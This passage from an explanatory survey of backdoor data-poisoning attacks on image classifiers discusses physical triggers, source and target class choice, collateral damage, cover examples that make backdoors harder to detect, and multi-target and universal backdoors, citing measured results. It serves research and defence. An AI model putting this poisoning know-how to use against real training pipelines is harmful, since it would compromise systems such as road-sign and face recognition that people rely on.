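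In a second version of the attack, Gu and colleagues gave the stickered signs random wrong labels instead of a single target label, so the attacker could make the network fail but could not choose which wrong label it gave. Accuracy on signs with the yellow square fell to 1.3%, against 82.0% for the ordinary network.

For the physical test, the researchers stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which is the network's score for that one photograph rather than a success rate over many. The test shows that a real sticker can activate a backdoor planted with digital ones, but not how reliably it would do so from a moving car or in poor light.

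### Glasses, beards and tennis balls

The face-recognition study by Chen and colleagues is a second physical case, with real sunglasses and reading glasses as triggers. To test one volunteer, they poisoned the training data with real photographs of the other four, along with digitally edited faces, so the model had to recognise the glasses on a face it had not seen in training. Some photographs taken from extreme angles still activated the backdoor, even with little more than the side of the glasses visible, while other pairs of glasses never activated it.

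The attack didn't work without the real photographs. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, measured how much difference such photographs make. They carried out two dirty-label attacks for each of four objects. In one, they pasted a digital image of the object into the training photographs. In the other, they used photographs taken with the real object in the scene. They then tested both on real photographs, with networks that had learned from other images and whose parameters could all change during the new training:

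| Trigger | Success after training on pasted images | Success after training on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses on a face | 17.3% | 99.5% |
| Fake beard on a face | 59.5% | 100% |
| Tennis ball near a cat | 26.6% | 73.0% |
| Phone near a cat | 1.2% | 56.4% |

Their explanation is that a pasted image is identical every time, so the network can memorise that exact pattern. A real tennis ball looks different in every photograph, so a network that has memorised one image of it may not recognise another. The attack worked better on faces, where glasses and beards always appear in about the same place, than on cats, where the object could be anywhere and any size.

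The comparison somewhat favours the real photographs, because the attack could also use some of the test photographs for training. That overlap is too small to explain the gap. Each attack used about 30 poisoned examples, while the collection held on average about 140 photographs of each person with each object and about 470 of the cats with each object. Even if the network had memorised every overlapping photograph, this would add roughly 20 percentage points for the faces and 6 for the cats.

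The stop-sign test seems to conflict with this result, because digital stickers were enough there. But Gu and colleagues scaled their stickers to the signs, and a flat yellow square is easier to imitate digitally than a pair of glasses. They also tested only one photograph, so the result may have been luck.

Another drawback of everyday objects as triggers is that other people use them. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, argue that a backdoor that responds to anyone in sunglasses would be of little use, because innocent wearers would set it off and report the fault. They also found that a model trained without poisoned images mistook one volunteer in sunglasses for the intended target in 26% of photographs, possibly because the target's own eyeglasses looked similar. Researchers studying physical triggers therefore need to test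 an unpoisoned model on the same photographs, or they may blame the backdoor for errors that the model would have made anyway.

### Later families of triggers

The 2025 survey by Abbasi and colleagues divides image triggers into four families. Patches and blended patterns are the two oldest. *Semantic* triggers are natural parts of a scene, such as an accessory or the colour of someone's clothes. *Transformation* triggers alter the whole image without adding a separate object. The families overlap, and the survey lists the glasses trigger used by Chen and colleagues under more than one.

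Much of the later work tried to make triggers harder to see. In 2020, researchers used faint reflections, like those in a window, as a trigger. Others hid a trigger that appears only after software resizes the image, which many systems do automatically before classification. In 2021, an attack called WaNet used a slight warp, in which each pixel takes its value from a point a short distance away. The blending formula doesn't apply to WaNet because there is no trigger image $k$ to mix in. As Abad and colleagues describe it, WaNet warps and relabels 10% of the training images, and adds a warp and random noise to another 20% without changing their labels. An insider who can add only a few examples couldn't carry out this attack.

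Other attacks give each image its own trigger. One from 2020 trains a second network to generate a pattern for each input, and a pattern made for one image is not meant to work on another. One from 2021 uses a network to hide a short string in each image as tiny changes to its pixels. Abbasi and colleagues consider such triggers substantially harder to detect than patches, because many defences search for a single pattern shared by all the poisoned examples.

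According to the survey, however, making a trigger harder to see often makes it more likely to fail when a camera or heavy image processing alters the picture. Abbasi and colleagues therefore want studies to report both how visible a trigger is and whether it survives realistic processing.

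## How is the source class chosen, and does the trigger stay confined to it?

With $K$ classes and one target, an attacker can put the trigger on examples from as few as one or as many as $K-1$ other classes. The choice depends mainly on the mistake the attacker wants. One source class is enough to make a car misread stop signs, but the trigger has to work on nearly every face if it is to let any accomplice in a certain pair of glasses through a door. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a narrower aim, in which a face-recognition system mistakes one dishonest system administrator for the chief executive but still recognises everyone else who shows the trigger.

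A visible trigger limits the choice of source class, because the object has to look natural in the source images. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, give the example of a bird in flight, which suits a class whose photographs mostly contain sky but not a class of underwater scenes. In one of their poisoned images, a tennis ball lies near a chihuahua and the label is "Abyssinian", a breed of cat. In many datasets it is very hard to find an object that looks natural in every class. An attacker who instead adds a faint pattern across the whole image can choose any source class.

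One label can also cover many kinds of example. In the speech attack by Thebaud and colleagues, the source class was a catch-all category of words.

### Poisoning one class or many

Truong and colleagues compared *one-to-one* poisoning, in which all the poisoned images come from one source class, with *many-to-one* poisoning, in which they come from every class except the target. Both used the same number of poisoned images, and in many-to-one poisoning each source class contributed in proportion to its size. For example, to poison 10% of the 980 dandelions in their flower photographs this way, they replaced 98 dandelions with about 23 daisies, 24 roses, 22 sunflowers and 29 tulips, all carrying the trigger and the label "dandelion".

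Adding the 98 images without removing any would have enlarged the target class, and a model may favour a class just because it is common. A change in accuracy or attack success could then have come from the class sizes instead of the trigger. Replacement avoids this, but the model sees fewer genuine target-class images. When Truong and colleagues increased the share of poison, accuracy on held-out images from the poisoned dataset fell steadily, and they point to this loss of genuine images as an explanation.

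Many-to-one poisoning succeeded much more often than one-to-one poisoning with all three network designs. On the flowers, one-to-one poisoning succeeded between 13% and 54% of the time and many-to-one between 35% and 72%. On CIFAR-10, the ranges were 27% to 58% for one-to-one and 73% to 97% for many-to-one. Accuracy differed by at most four percentage points. Truong and colleagues suggest that a model learns the trigger better when it appears on many classes that all have the same false label.

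But the test images may explain much of the gap. Truong and colleagues describe a test set that leaves out only the target class. If they used it for both strategies, most of the one-to-one test images came from classes they had never poisoned. Let $a$ be the success rate on the source class and $c$ the average rate on the other eight non-target classes of CIFAR-10. The score is then

$$\frac{a + 8c}{9}.$$

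A backdoor that worked every time on its source class and never on any other class would score only 11%. One network scored 58%, so it must also have classified at least 53% of the triggered images from the other eight classes as the target.

Other results suggest that one source class is enough when the test covers only that class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with a chessboard trigger too faint to see. With 1,000 poisoned automobiles in the training set, the networks assigned 97.4% of triggered automobiles to the target class. With 900 poisoned images, 100 from each of nine classes, they assigned 99.0% of triggered images from those classes to the target. The difference of 1.6 points is far smaller than the 18 to 46 points that Truong and colleagues found.

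Xiang and colleagues found that an attack with nine source classes needed fewer poisoned images than an attack with one. This weakens their argument that an attacker may avoid using many source classes because doing so would put too many triggered examples into the training set. The nine-class attacker does need access to examples from all nine classes, though.

### Collateral damage

In the one-class attacks, Xiang and colleagues also tested the trigger on classes they had not poisoned. They found that it often worked there too, and named this *collateral damage*. With $S$ as the set of source classes and $t$ as the target, its rate is

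$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \notin S \cup \{t\}\right].$$

This is the attack success rate measured on the classes the attacker did not choose.

Their source class was "automobile" and their target was "truck". They used two triggers, the faint chessboard and a change to four pixels, and trained 25 networks with each. For every network, they added the trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight remaining classes and counted how many were classified as trucks. That gave 200 rates per trigger, which they present as histograms. In many of the networks, a large share of the images from at least some of these classes were classified as trucks.

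Tang and colleagues measured the spread more fully on GTSRB, a German collection of about 39,000 training photographs of road signs in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto the poisoned signs and varied both the number of poisoned images and the number of source classes:

| Poisoned images | Source classes | Triggered source-class images sent to the target | Triggered images of all classes sent to the target |
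|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 99.6% | 54.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 400 | 2 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.7% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

With 200 poisoned images from a single class of sign, about 0.5% of the training set, adding the box made the model classify more than half of all signs as the target class. Increasing the poison to 2,000 images from the same class raised that share by only 12.5 percentage points. Spreading the 2,000 images over ten classes raised it by a further 28.7 points.

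Part of this last increase occurs because the final column includes the source classes. If the 43 classes were equal in size, ten source classes would supply 23% of the images, but the rate on the remaining classes would still rise from about 66% to about 95%. A trigger taught on more classes therefore spreads further to classes that were never poisoned. The success rate on the source classes barely changes from row to row, which is another reason to doubt that one-to-one poisoning is as weak as Truong and colleagues' figures suggest.

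Collateral damage may help the attacker, as with the glasses, where it lets more accomplices use the same trigger. It may also be a risk. In the stop-sign attack, a stray sticker on a warning sign could also produce a speed-limit reading and draw attention to the fault.

### Why does the trigger spread?

In the earlier example, 500 images of dogs with stickers are labeled "cat". A model trained on them could learn that a dog with a sticker is a cat, or that anything with a sticker is a cat. Both rules fit the training data equally well because no horse or ship in the set has a sticker.

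Researchers have offered two explanations for why the trigger can also work on images from other classes. Xiang and colleagues attribute this collateral damage to the attack being too imprecise to separate the source class from classes that look like it. *L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, suggests that the model may learn the trigger independently of the source class.

A further test by Tang and colleagues supports independent learning. They pasted the box onto random images from outside the 43 classes, and the poisoned models classified at least 98.7% of them as the target, even when the poisoned training images came from only one source class. The random images didn't particularly resemble the source class, so resemblance can't explain why the trigger worked.

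It may still explain why some classes suffer more than others. *L-RED* examined ten classifiers with the same source and target, and two of the remaining classes had clearly more collateral damage than the rest. The trigger also worked more often on images that belonged to no class (98.7%) than on genuine signs of all classes (54.6%), probably because a genuine sign has features that pull the model towards the correct answer, and the trigger has to outweigh them.

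How far the attack spreads beyond the source class also depends on the trigger. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) measured collateral damage, the share of triggered images from other classes that are classified as the target, for seven triggers on CIFAR-10. Each attack used one source class and roughly the least poison that gave a high success rate. Collateral damage was 54% for an opaque patch of three by three pixels and 58% for a faint chessboard, but only 3.6% for the warp used by WaNet and 2.5% for a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image. It isn't clear why the last two stayed so close to their source class. Both alter the whole image, but so does the chessboard, which spread the most.

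Collateral damage also varied with the dataset. With seven source classes, the chessboard trigger's collateral damage was 16% on road signs and 91% on a set of 40 classes of everyday objects. The networks and poisoning rates also differed between these two tests, so the images may not account for the whole difference. Researchers therefore have to test the other classes to find out whether a single-source attack has produced a source-specific or a source-agnostic backdoor.

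### Teaching the model where the trigger should not work

To make a backdoor source-specific, the attacker can add *cover examples*, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the running example, these would be horses and ships with stickers, still labelled "horse" and "ship". With these in the training data, the rule "anything with a sticker is a cat" gives wrong answers, but "a dog with a sticker is a cat" still fits.

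Tang and colleagues tested this on the road signs. Poisoned images from one source class made up 2% of the training set, or about 800 images. They then added different numbers of cover examples:

| Cover examples, as a share of the training set | Triggered source-class images sent to the target | Triggered images from other classes that the model misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% |
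| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% |

About 40 cover examples (0.1%) cut the error rate on other classes to 12.1%. Without cover examples, similar amounts of poison from one class had caused the model to classify around 60% of all triggered signs as the target. Increasing the cover examples from 0.6% to 1% made almost no further difference. If the last column counts every wrong answer, not just answers of the target class, little of the remaining 4.7% is due to the backdoor, because an unpoisoned model misclassified 3.6% of ordinary signs.

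The cover examples can come from only some of the classes. In their tests of defences, Tang and colleagues took them from two road-sign classes or three CIFAR-10 classes.

The *mixed-label* attack by Yang and colleagues works in the same way. It combines dirty-label examples from the source classes with triggered, correctly labelled examples from the classes that are neither source nor target. Yang and colleagues present the design as new, but the correctly labelled examples do the same job as the cover examples of 2019. Their contribution is to measure the effect across more triggers and datasets. On CIFAR-10, with one source class and as many cover examples as dirty-label ones, they found:

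| Trigger | Dirty-label share of the training set | Collateral damage without cover examples | Collateral damage with cover examples | Attack success without and with cover examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | 0.1% | 54.3% | 24.6% | 92.2%, 92.1% |
| Faint chessboard | 0.2% | 58.4% | 24.4% | 90.5%, 94.0% |
| One altered pixel | 3.0% | 36.4% | 4.3% | 93.0%, 92.0% |
| Faint patch | 2.0% | 41.8% | 6.5% | 90.5%, 91.7% |

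Collateral damage fell by more than half for every trigger, but in the two attacks with the least poison, a quarter of the triggered images from other classes were still classified as the target. This may be because those attacks also had the fewest cover examples, about 50 for the patch and 100 for the chessboard. Yang and colleagues varied the number of cover examples for the opaque patch. Twenty-five reduced collateral damage from 54.3% to 29.3%, and 150 reduced it to 11.8%, while attack success fell from 92.2% to 88.9%.

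Cover examples lowered attack success more on the everyday objects. Depending on the trigger, they reduced it by 4 to 13 points, while cutting collateral damage from 83–91% to 20–34%. This may be because the model now has to recognise both the trigger and the source class, which is harder when it often misclassifies clean images. Its clean accuracy was about 65% on this set, compared with about 91% on CIFAR-10.

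Cover examples also require wider access to the data. The insider has to add triggered examples to several classes, which doubled the number of triggered images in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Someone who compares labels with images will find nothing wrong with the additional ones, but will have more chances to notice that the same sticker keeps appearing.

A source-specific backdoor is harder to confirm as well as harder to detect automatically. If an investigator tries a suspicious sticker on a few road signs and none of them belongs to the source class, the model will probably classify them all correctly. The investigator has to try the sticker on every class before concluding that it does nothing.

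### Do some source classes make better poison?

The source class might also affect how much poison the attacker needs. A truck relabelled as an automobile might teach the model the trigger more efficiently than a relabelled frog, because trucks already look somewhat like automobiles. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea while looking for the most effective examples to poison.

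Their search starts with a random group of poisoned examples and trains a network on them together with the clean data. It scores each poisoned example, keeps the highest-scoring ones, replaces the rest with new random choices, and repeats. The main score counts *forgetting events*, when the network assigns a poisoned example to the target class at one training step and to another class at the next. Examples that the network learns early and never forgets seem to add little to the attack. In one test, 62% of the poisoned examples had no forgetting events, and removing the least-forgotten first barely affected attack success until about 60% of them were gone.

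The search did favour some source classes. Li, Xia and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with each of the ten classes as the target. With no preference, each class would have supplied 10% or 11% of the selected examples. Trucks were the most common choice when the target was "automobile", at 19.6%, and automobiles were the most common when it was "truck", at 18.8%. Dogs came first for "cat", and cats for "dog". Resemblance to the target doesn't explain every case, though, since trucks also came first for "horse".

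They then drew random examples in the same class proportions as the selected ones. If the classes were responsible for the improvement, these examples should have worked better than an even mixture. Averaged over the ten targets, the success rates were:

- 83.2% for random examples drawn evenly from the classes,
- 83.3% for random examples in the proportions the search had chosen,
- 90.0% for the examples the search had chosen.

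Matching the class proportions gained almost nothing. Li, Xia and colleagues conclude that the class distribution is "a symptom, not a cause". Other trucks don't necessarily share what makes a particular truck useful.

This is good evidence against choosing classes by resemblance in a many-to-one attack, but the proportions tested were fairly even, with every class supplying less than a fifth of the poison. Taking every example from trucks instead of frogs would be a bigger change, and the experiment doesn't show that it would matter as little.

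An example that is good poison for one trigger may not be good for another. Li, Xia and colleagues chose examples using one trigger and then attacked with a different one. Examples chosen with a Hello Kitty picture as the trigger also worked well with other triggers, but examples chosen with a rainbow-coloured tube did not. The advantage therefore comes from the combination of image and trigger.

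The attacker needs a large part of the training data to find these examples, and has to train a network repeatedly. In separate tests, random selection succeeded 87.1% of the time on average. The search raised this to 92.3% when the attacker had all the training data, and to 89.7%, about half the gain, with only a quarter of it. An insider who has seen none of the genuine data, like the one in the face-recognition study, would have to search among other images and hope that the result carried over.

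## How is the target class chosen, and does the choice matter?

An attacker usually picks a target class because that answer benefits them. In the face-recognition attack, the target is an employee who is allowed to enter the building. In the road-sign attack, it is a speed-limit sign, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for one may not stop at the junction. In the speech attack by Thebaud and colleagues, the targets were the commands "left" and "on". The target must also be one of the model's existing classes, so if a model recognizes three kinds of sign, an attacker can only make it misclassify a stop sign as one of the other two.

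If only one target class is useful, the attacker has to use it even if it is hard for the model to learn. Often several classes would work. For example, many employees may be able to open the same door, and an attacker who knew which of them were easy targets could get in with less poisoned data. A defender who knew this could check those employees' photographs first.

### Ninety pairs of digits

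Gu and colleagues attacked all 90 ordered pairs of handwritten digits. The attack failed most often when the source was 1 and the target was 5, but the failure rate was only 0.09%, or one image out of the 1,135 ones in the standard test set. It failed less often on every other pair, including digits that look alike, such as 3 and 8.

This shows that a network can learn any of the 90 pairs, even when the attacker can't change its design. It doesn't show that all targets are equally easy to learn, because any difference between them would be hard to see when every attack works almost every time. Gu and colleagues note that the dataset is considered a "toy" benchmark, and an ordinary network reads 99.5% of the digits correctly. They also used a lot of poison, and describe 10% of the training set as a small share.

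Some of the digit attacks required changes to training settings, such as the step size, before the network would learn the poisoned data. Some target classes may therefore have been harder to attack than the final error rates suggest. An outsourced trainer can make such changes, but an insider who can only add examples can't.

### Targets on harder datasets

Most comparisons of target classes on harder datasets use clean-label attacks, and their results differ on how much the choice matters. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) used faint reflections as the trigger on German road signs, and attack success stayed between 88.0% and 91.8% across five target classes. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested a clean-label version of the patch attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack worked 96.3% of the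 time with one target class and 46.6% with another.

A clean-label attack's result depends directly on what the target-class images look like, whereas in a dirty-label attack the target class supplies only the label. The wide range of results on CIFAR-100 is therefore weak evidence that dirty-label attacks vary as much.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) studied image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel rather than one class to the whole image. With cars as the source class, the attack succeeded on more than 91% of the poisoned samples for every target class tested.

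### Does the size of the target class matter?

Many real datasets have a few large classes and many small ones. A small target class could help a dirty-label attacker, because it takes fewer poisoned examples to outnumber the genuine ones. In the speech attack, for instance, about 60% of the recordings labelled "left" were poisoned.

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, tested this on an uneven version of CIFAR-10, in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. They compared two dirty-label attacks with two clean-label ones:

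| Attack | Success with a large target class | Success with a small target class |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet's warp (dirty-label) | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| A generated pattern for each image (dirty-label) | 93.5% | 93.9% |
| Label-consistent attack (clean-label) | 86.7% | 33.7% |
| Faint wave pattern (clean-label) | 90.8% | 41.4% |

The size of the target class made almost no difference to the dirty-label attacks, but both clean-label attacks lost more than half their success when the class was small. Pang and colleagues explain that a clean-label attacker can only poison images from the target class, and a small class has too few of them. They suggest that WaNet did slightly better with a small class because poisoned images dominated it, making the link between trigger and label easier to learn. Their attacker controlled the whole training process, so the result may not carry over to an insider.

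*Wicked Oddities* (2024) also found that clean-label attacks tend to do worse on small target classes, but not consistently. Success rates were 48.1% for a class of 1,500 images, 43.9% for 900, 1.7% for 300 and 16.3% for 150, so something other than size must also have affected the result.

A very large target class may also help a dirty-label attacker. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept one class of handwritten digits at full size, shrank the other nine, and relabelled some images from the small classes as the large one. With the same number of poisoned images, the attack succeeded more often as the classes became more uneven. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards the largest class. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of target size, because the source classes shrank as the imbalance grew. In the most uneven dataset, each source class had only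 about 30 images, which left far fewer correctly labelled examples to counteract the poison.

### One trigger, several targets

So far each attack has had one target. The same trigger can also produce different answers for different classes. Let $G(y)$ be the label that the attacker wants for a triggered input whose true class is $y$, let $K$ be the number of classes, and let $X$ be the number of different targets that $G$ produces. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, distinguish three schemes:

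- *All-to-one* ($X = 1$): the trigger sends every class to the same target.
- *All-to-X* ($X > 1$): the attacker divides the classes into $X$ groups, and the trigger sends each group to its own target.
- *All-to-all* ($X = K$): every class has its own target. The usual rule is $G(y) = (y + 1) \bmod K$, which sends each class to the next and the last class to the first.

Gu and colleagues tried the all-to-all scheme on digits, so that a triggered 3 became a 4 and a triggered 9 became a 0. The backdoor failed on 0.56% of triggered images on average, which is still very low but about six times the rate for the worst single source-target pair.

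The failure rate was close to the same network's 0.48% error rate on clean digits. For the digits 6 and 9, the two rates were identical. This makes sense because the network has to identify a 6 before it can output "7". If it misclassifies the 6 as a 5, it will probably output "6", and the attack fails. With a single target, the network can output the attacker's label based on the trigger alone.

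Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so the need to recognise the source class should matter more there. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with a white square of three by three pixels as the trigger:

| Number of targets | Attack success at a 0.2% poisoning rate | Attack success at a 5% poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all-to-one) | 87.8% | 97.4% |
| 2 | below 72% | 89.2% |
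| 5 | 50.7% | 87.6% |
| 10 (all-to-all) | 43.8% | 86.7% |

At a 0.2% poisoning rate, the training set contains 100 poisoned images. With one target, all 100 train the model to predict the same label, but with ten targets, each source class has only about ten poisoned images for its own target label, and the model can't learn a simple rule such as "anything with a white square is a cat". At 5%, each source class has about 250 poisoned images, and most of the gap between one target and ten disappears.

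The rest of the gap may remain. An ordinary network of the same design classifies 91.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. If the model must recognise the true class to determine the target class, an all-to-all attack is unlikely to succeed much more often than that. An all-to-one attack doesn't have this limit, and at 5% its success rate exceeded 91.7%.

Two observations in the extended version of the paper (2025) support this explanation. With one target, the model learned the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones, but with ten targets it learned them more slowly. With five targets and the same poisoning rate, small patches worked about 90% of the time, while patterns blended over the whole image worked less than 80%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a pattern over the whole image obscures features the model needs to recognise the source class.

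The schemes also differ in how well they resist defences. At the 5% poisoning rate, each of six defences cut attack success to 12.1% or less when the attack had one target, but none cut it below 43% when the attack had five.

All-to-all attacks don't always work this well, though. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) tried one on networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, using recordings of hand gestures. The attack succeeded only 63.9% of the time on average, and doubling the amount of poison reduced that to 11.8%.

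### Similar sources and distant targets

In earlier all-to-X attacks, researchers chose targets at random or assigned each class the next one as its target. Wang and colleagues suspected that these arbitrary assignments weakened the attacks. They proposed grouping similar source classes and giving each group a target class unlike its members.

A model's internal features for cats and dogs are similar, so it can learn one boundary around both. A group of dogs and trucks needs a more complicated boundary. If cats and dogs are the source classes, truck is a better target than bird, because the model's features for birds overlap more with those for cats and dogs, and the overlap interferes with learning the new label.

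Assignments made on these principles raised attack success by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 16.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.1 on Tiny ImageNet. The gains were probably larger on the last two because a random assignment is very unlikely to be a good one when there are 100 or 200 classes.

When there were few targets, nearly all of the benefit came from the grouping. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, using random groups led to a drop of 23.8 points, while using random targets led to a drop of only 0.8. With 100 targets, grouping can't help because each class is in its own group, and the choice of targets mattered more, making a difference of 7.1 points.

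The evidence for distant targets has other weaknesses. Wang and colleagues compared all-to-all assignments on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.416 between distance and attack success, which they describe as not statistically significant. Two other studies give evidence for similar targets instead. *Poisoning the Pixels* reports that its preferred class pairs for attacks are among the most similar. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), the target was the 50 km/h speed-limit sign, and other speed-limit signs were generally easier to attack than the remaining signs.

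These results may be compatible. The speed-limit attack was a clean-label attack with a single target, so the trigger only had to push the model's prediction towards one class. A 30 km/h sign also already looks much like a 50 km/h sign. With several targets, the model has to learn a different target class for each group, and similar classes are easier to confuse. Nobody has shown that a distant target is better in an ordinary dirty-label attack with one source and one target.

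### Poisoning one class to reach another

An attacker who tampers with a public dataset may not know which class will be useful to target, because other people can reuse the trained model for many purposes. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) therefore tried to make every class a possible target. They gave each class its own trigger, a small grid of black and white squares in one corner of the image. Classes with similar features got similar grids, so that learning one trigger would help the model learn others.

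They tested this on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training images in each. With 2,000 poisoned images, or two for each target, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average. Unrelated random grids succeeded 0.1% of the time with the same amount of poison. Success varied widely between targets. Half of them had success rates of about 98% or more, while the attack never worked on at least one.

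Schneider and colleagues also measured how much the poison in one class helps an attack on another. They gave each of 100 classes exactly one poisoned image, then added more and more poison to the other 900. Attack success on the first 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. When they concentrated the additional poison in another 100 classes instead of spreading it over 900, success on the first 100 was still 67.7%. Random grids did not produce this effect.

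Suppose a company carefully checks the images labelled "stop sign" but ignores less important classes, such as household objects. If one of 1,300 stop sign images is poisoned, a random check of 130 would miss it nine times out of ten. That image has almost no effect on its own, but combined with poisoned images among the household objects, it can create a working backdoor with "stop sign" as its target. Schneider and colleagues conclude that protecting even a few valuable classes requires protecting the whole dataset.

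That conclusion is sound for a company that only samples its important classes. It is less certain for one that checks every image in them, because each of the 100 classes in the experiment still had one poisoned image. Removing that image might stop the attack, or the model might generalize from the related triggers to the missing one. The attacker must also be able to change images and labels throughout the dataset. That might be possible with data collected from the web, but the insider in the face-recognition study does not have this access.

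### Choosing the target at the time of use

In an all-to-all attack, the attacker fixes each class's target before training. If the trigger turns a 3 into a 4, the same trigger can't later turn a 3 into an 8. A universal backdoor removes this restriction because the attacker can choose the target after training by using the trigger grid for that class.

*Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class. It uses a trained network to generate a faint trigger for each image and target. However, the attacker has to control the victim's training. The attack in Huang and Wong's *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2025) only requires poisoning the data. Its triggers are small pixel changes, found with an ordinary classifier, that make an image look slightly more like the desired target.

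They compared this with a simpler attack that assigns a separate patch to each target. Both were dirty-label attacks with a poisoning rate of 1%:

| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned images per target (approximate) | Success with a separate patch for each target | Success with Huang and Wong's triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 94.7% | 98.5% |
| German road signs | 43 | 9 | 23.6% | 85.5% |
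| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 5 | 0.2% | 22.2% |

Both attacks did worse with more classes, but the number of poisoned images per target also fell from about 50 to 5. Having fewer examples may explain much of the drop in success. When Huang and Wong raised the poisoning rate on Tiny ImageNet from 1% to 10%, success increased by about 51 percentage points.

Huang and Wong's triggers already push an image towards the target class, so the attack partly resembles evasion, which needs no poisoning. They report that the same changes had a low success rate against models trained on clean data, so the poison does contribute. But to choose the target freely, the attacker needs the clean training set to build the classifier that makes the triggers, and must compute a new trigger for every image, which would be hard to do with a sticker on a real road sign.

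## Why does the model learn the trigger, and how many examples does it take?

Suppose a poisoned image is a photograph of a dog with a sticker added and the label "cat". The model can't predict that label from the dog's ears, fur and snout, because in other photographs those features go with the label "dog". It can predict the label from the sticker, which is the one feature that all the poisoned images share and which always appears with the label "cat". Training strengthens the features that help the model predict labels, so the model learns to associate the sticker with "cat".

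A simplified model with two classes shows how large the effect can be. Let $u$ be the evidence from ordinary features, positive for a cat and negative for a dog. Let $k$ be 1 if the image has a sticker and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be the weight the model gives to the sticker, which starts at zero. The model's probability for "cat" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u+vk)}}.$$

The usual loss for such a model is $-\ln p$ when the label is "cat", so each stickered image labelled "cat" pushes $v$ up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose the model is already 99% sure of ordinary photographs, so $u$ is about 4.6 for cats and −4.6 for dogs. A stickered dog labelled "cat" has $p = 0.01$ and a push of 0.99. A stickered cat has $p = 0.99$ and a push of only 0.01, because the model's prediction is already almost correct.

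Training on the stickered dog raises $v$ strongly until it reaches about 4.6, where the sticker outweighs the dog's features. Beyond that point the model also calls a new stickered dog a cat, so the same change that fits the poisoned examples makes the attack work. The mislabelled dogs also affect the weights on ordinary features, but thousands of correctly labelled dogs counteract this. No ordinary image has the sticker, so nothing lowers $v$ unless the attacker adds cover examples.

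### The same trigger with correct labels

If this account is right, the attack should fail when the labels are correct. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by putting an ordinary corner patch only on genuine images of the target class. Even with 1,250 patched images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With wrong labels, about 75 patched images were enough for a very successful attack.

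They then made the correctly labelled images harder to classify, using small pixel changes that mislead a separate network. With 75 of these altered images, the attack worked more than half the time on half of the classes, and larger changes worked better. This is consistent with Li, Xia and colleagues' search for efficient poison, which favoured examples that the network kept forgetting.

Making images harder to classify does not always strengthen the attack. When Turner and colleagues added random noise to the images instead, a little noise helped the attack but a lot ruined it. They suggest that a very noisy image has no clear features for the trigger to overcome, so the model needs only a weak link between trigger and label. That link fails on a clear photograph of another class. In the simplified model, a very noisy image has $u$ near zero, so a small $v$ is enough to fit it, whereas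 a mislabelled dog requires a much larger $v$.

Turner and colleagues tested whether a network learns the trigger or just memorises each poisoned image and its label. They tracked the loss on 300 altered automobile images throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. Without it, the loss on the same images stayed high, so the network was relying on the trigger. This was a clean-label attack, but when an image is mislabelled, its ordinary features are even less useful for predicting the label.

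A model can also learn a trigger from correctly labelled images. The trigger in *Checkerboard* makes neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, by at most 4% of the brightness range. Neighbouring pixels in natural photographs are usually similar, so the pattern is statistically distinctive even though it is faint. With the trigger added to 20 correctly labelled images out of 50,000, the attack worked 95.7% of the time. Under the same limits, the method of Turner and colleagues worked 0.6% of the time.

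A sufficiently distinctive trigger may work with correct labels because the network learns it early in training, before it can recognise the target class from ordinary features. At that stage, even a correctly labelled image produces a large error to correct. The experiments with corner patches therefore show that a wrong label makes an ordinary trigger much easier to learn, but is not necessary when the trigger is distinctive enough.

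### Filters and neurons that respond to the trigger

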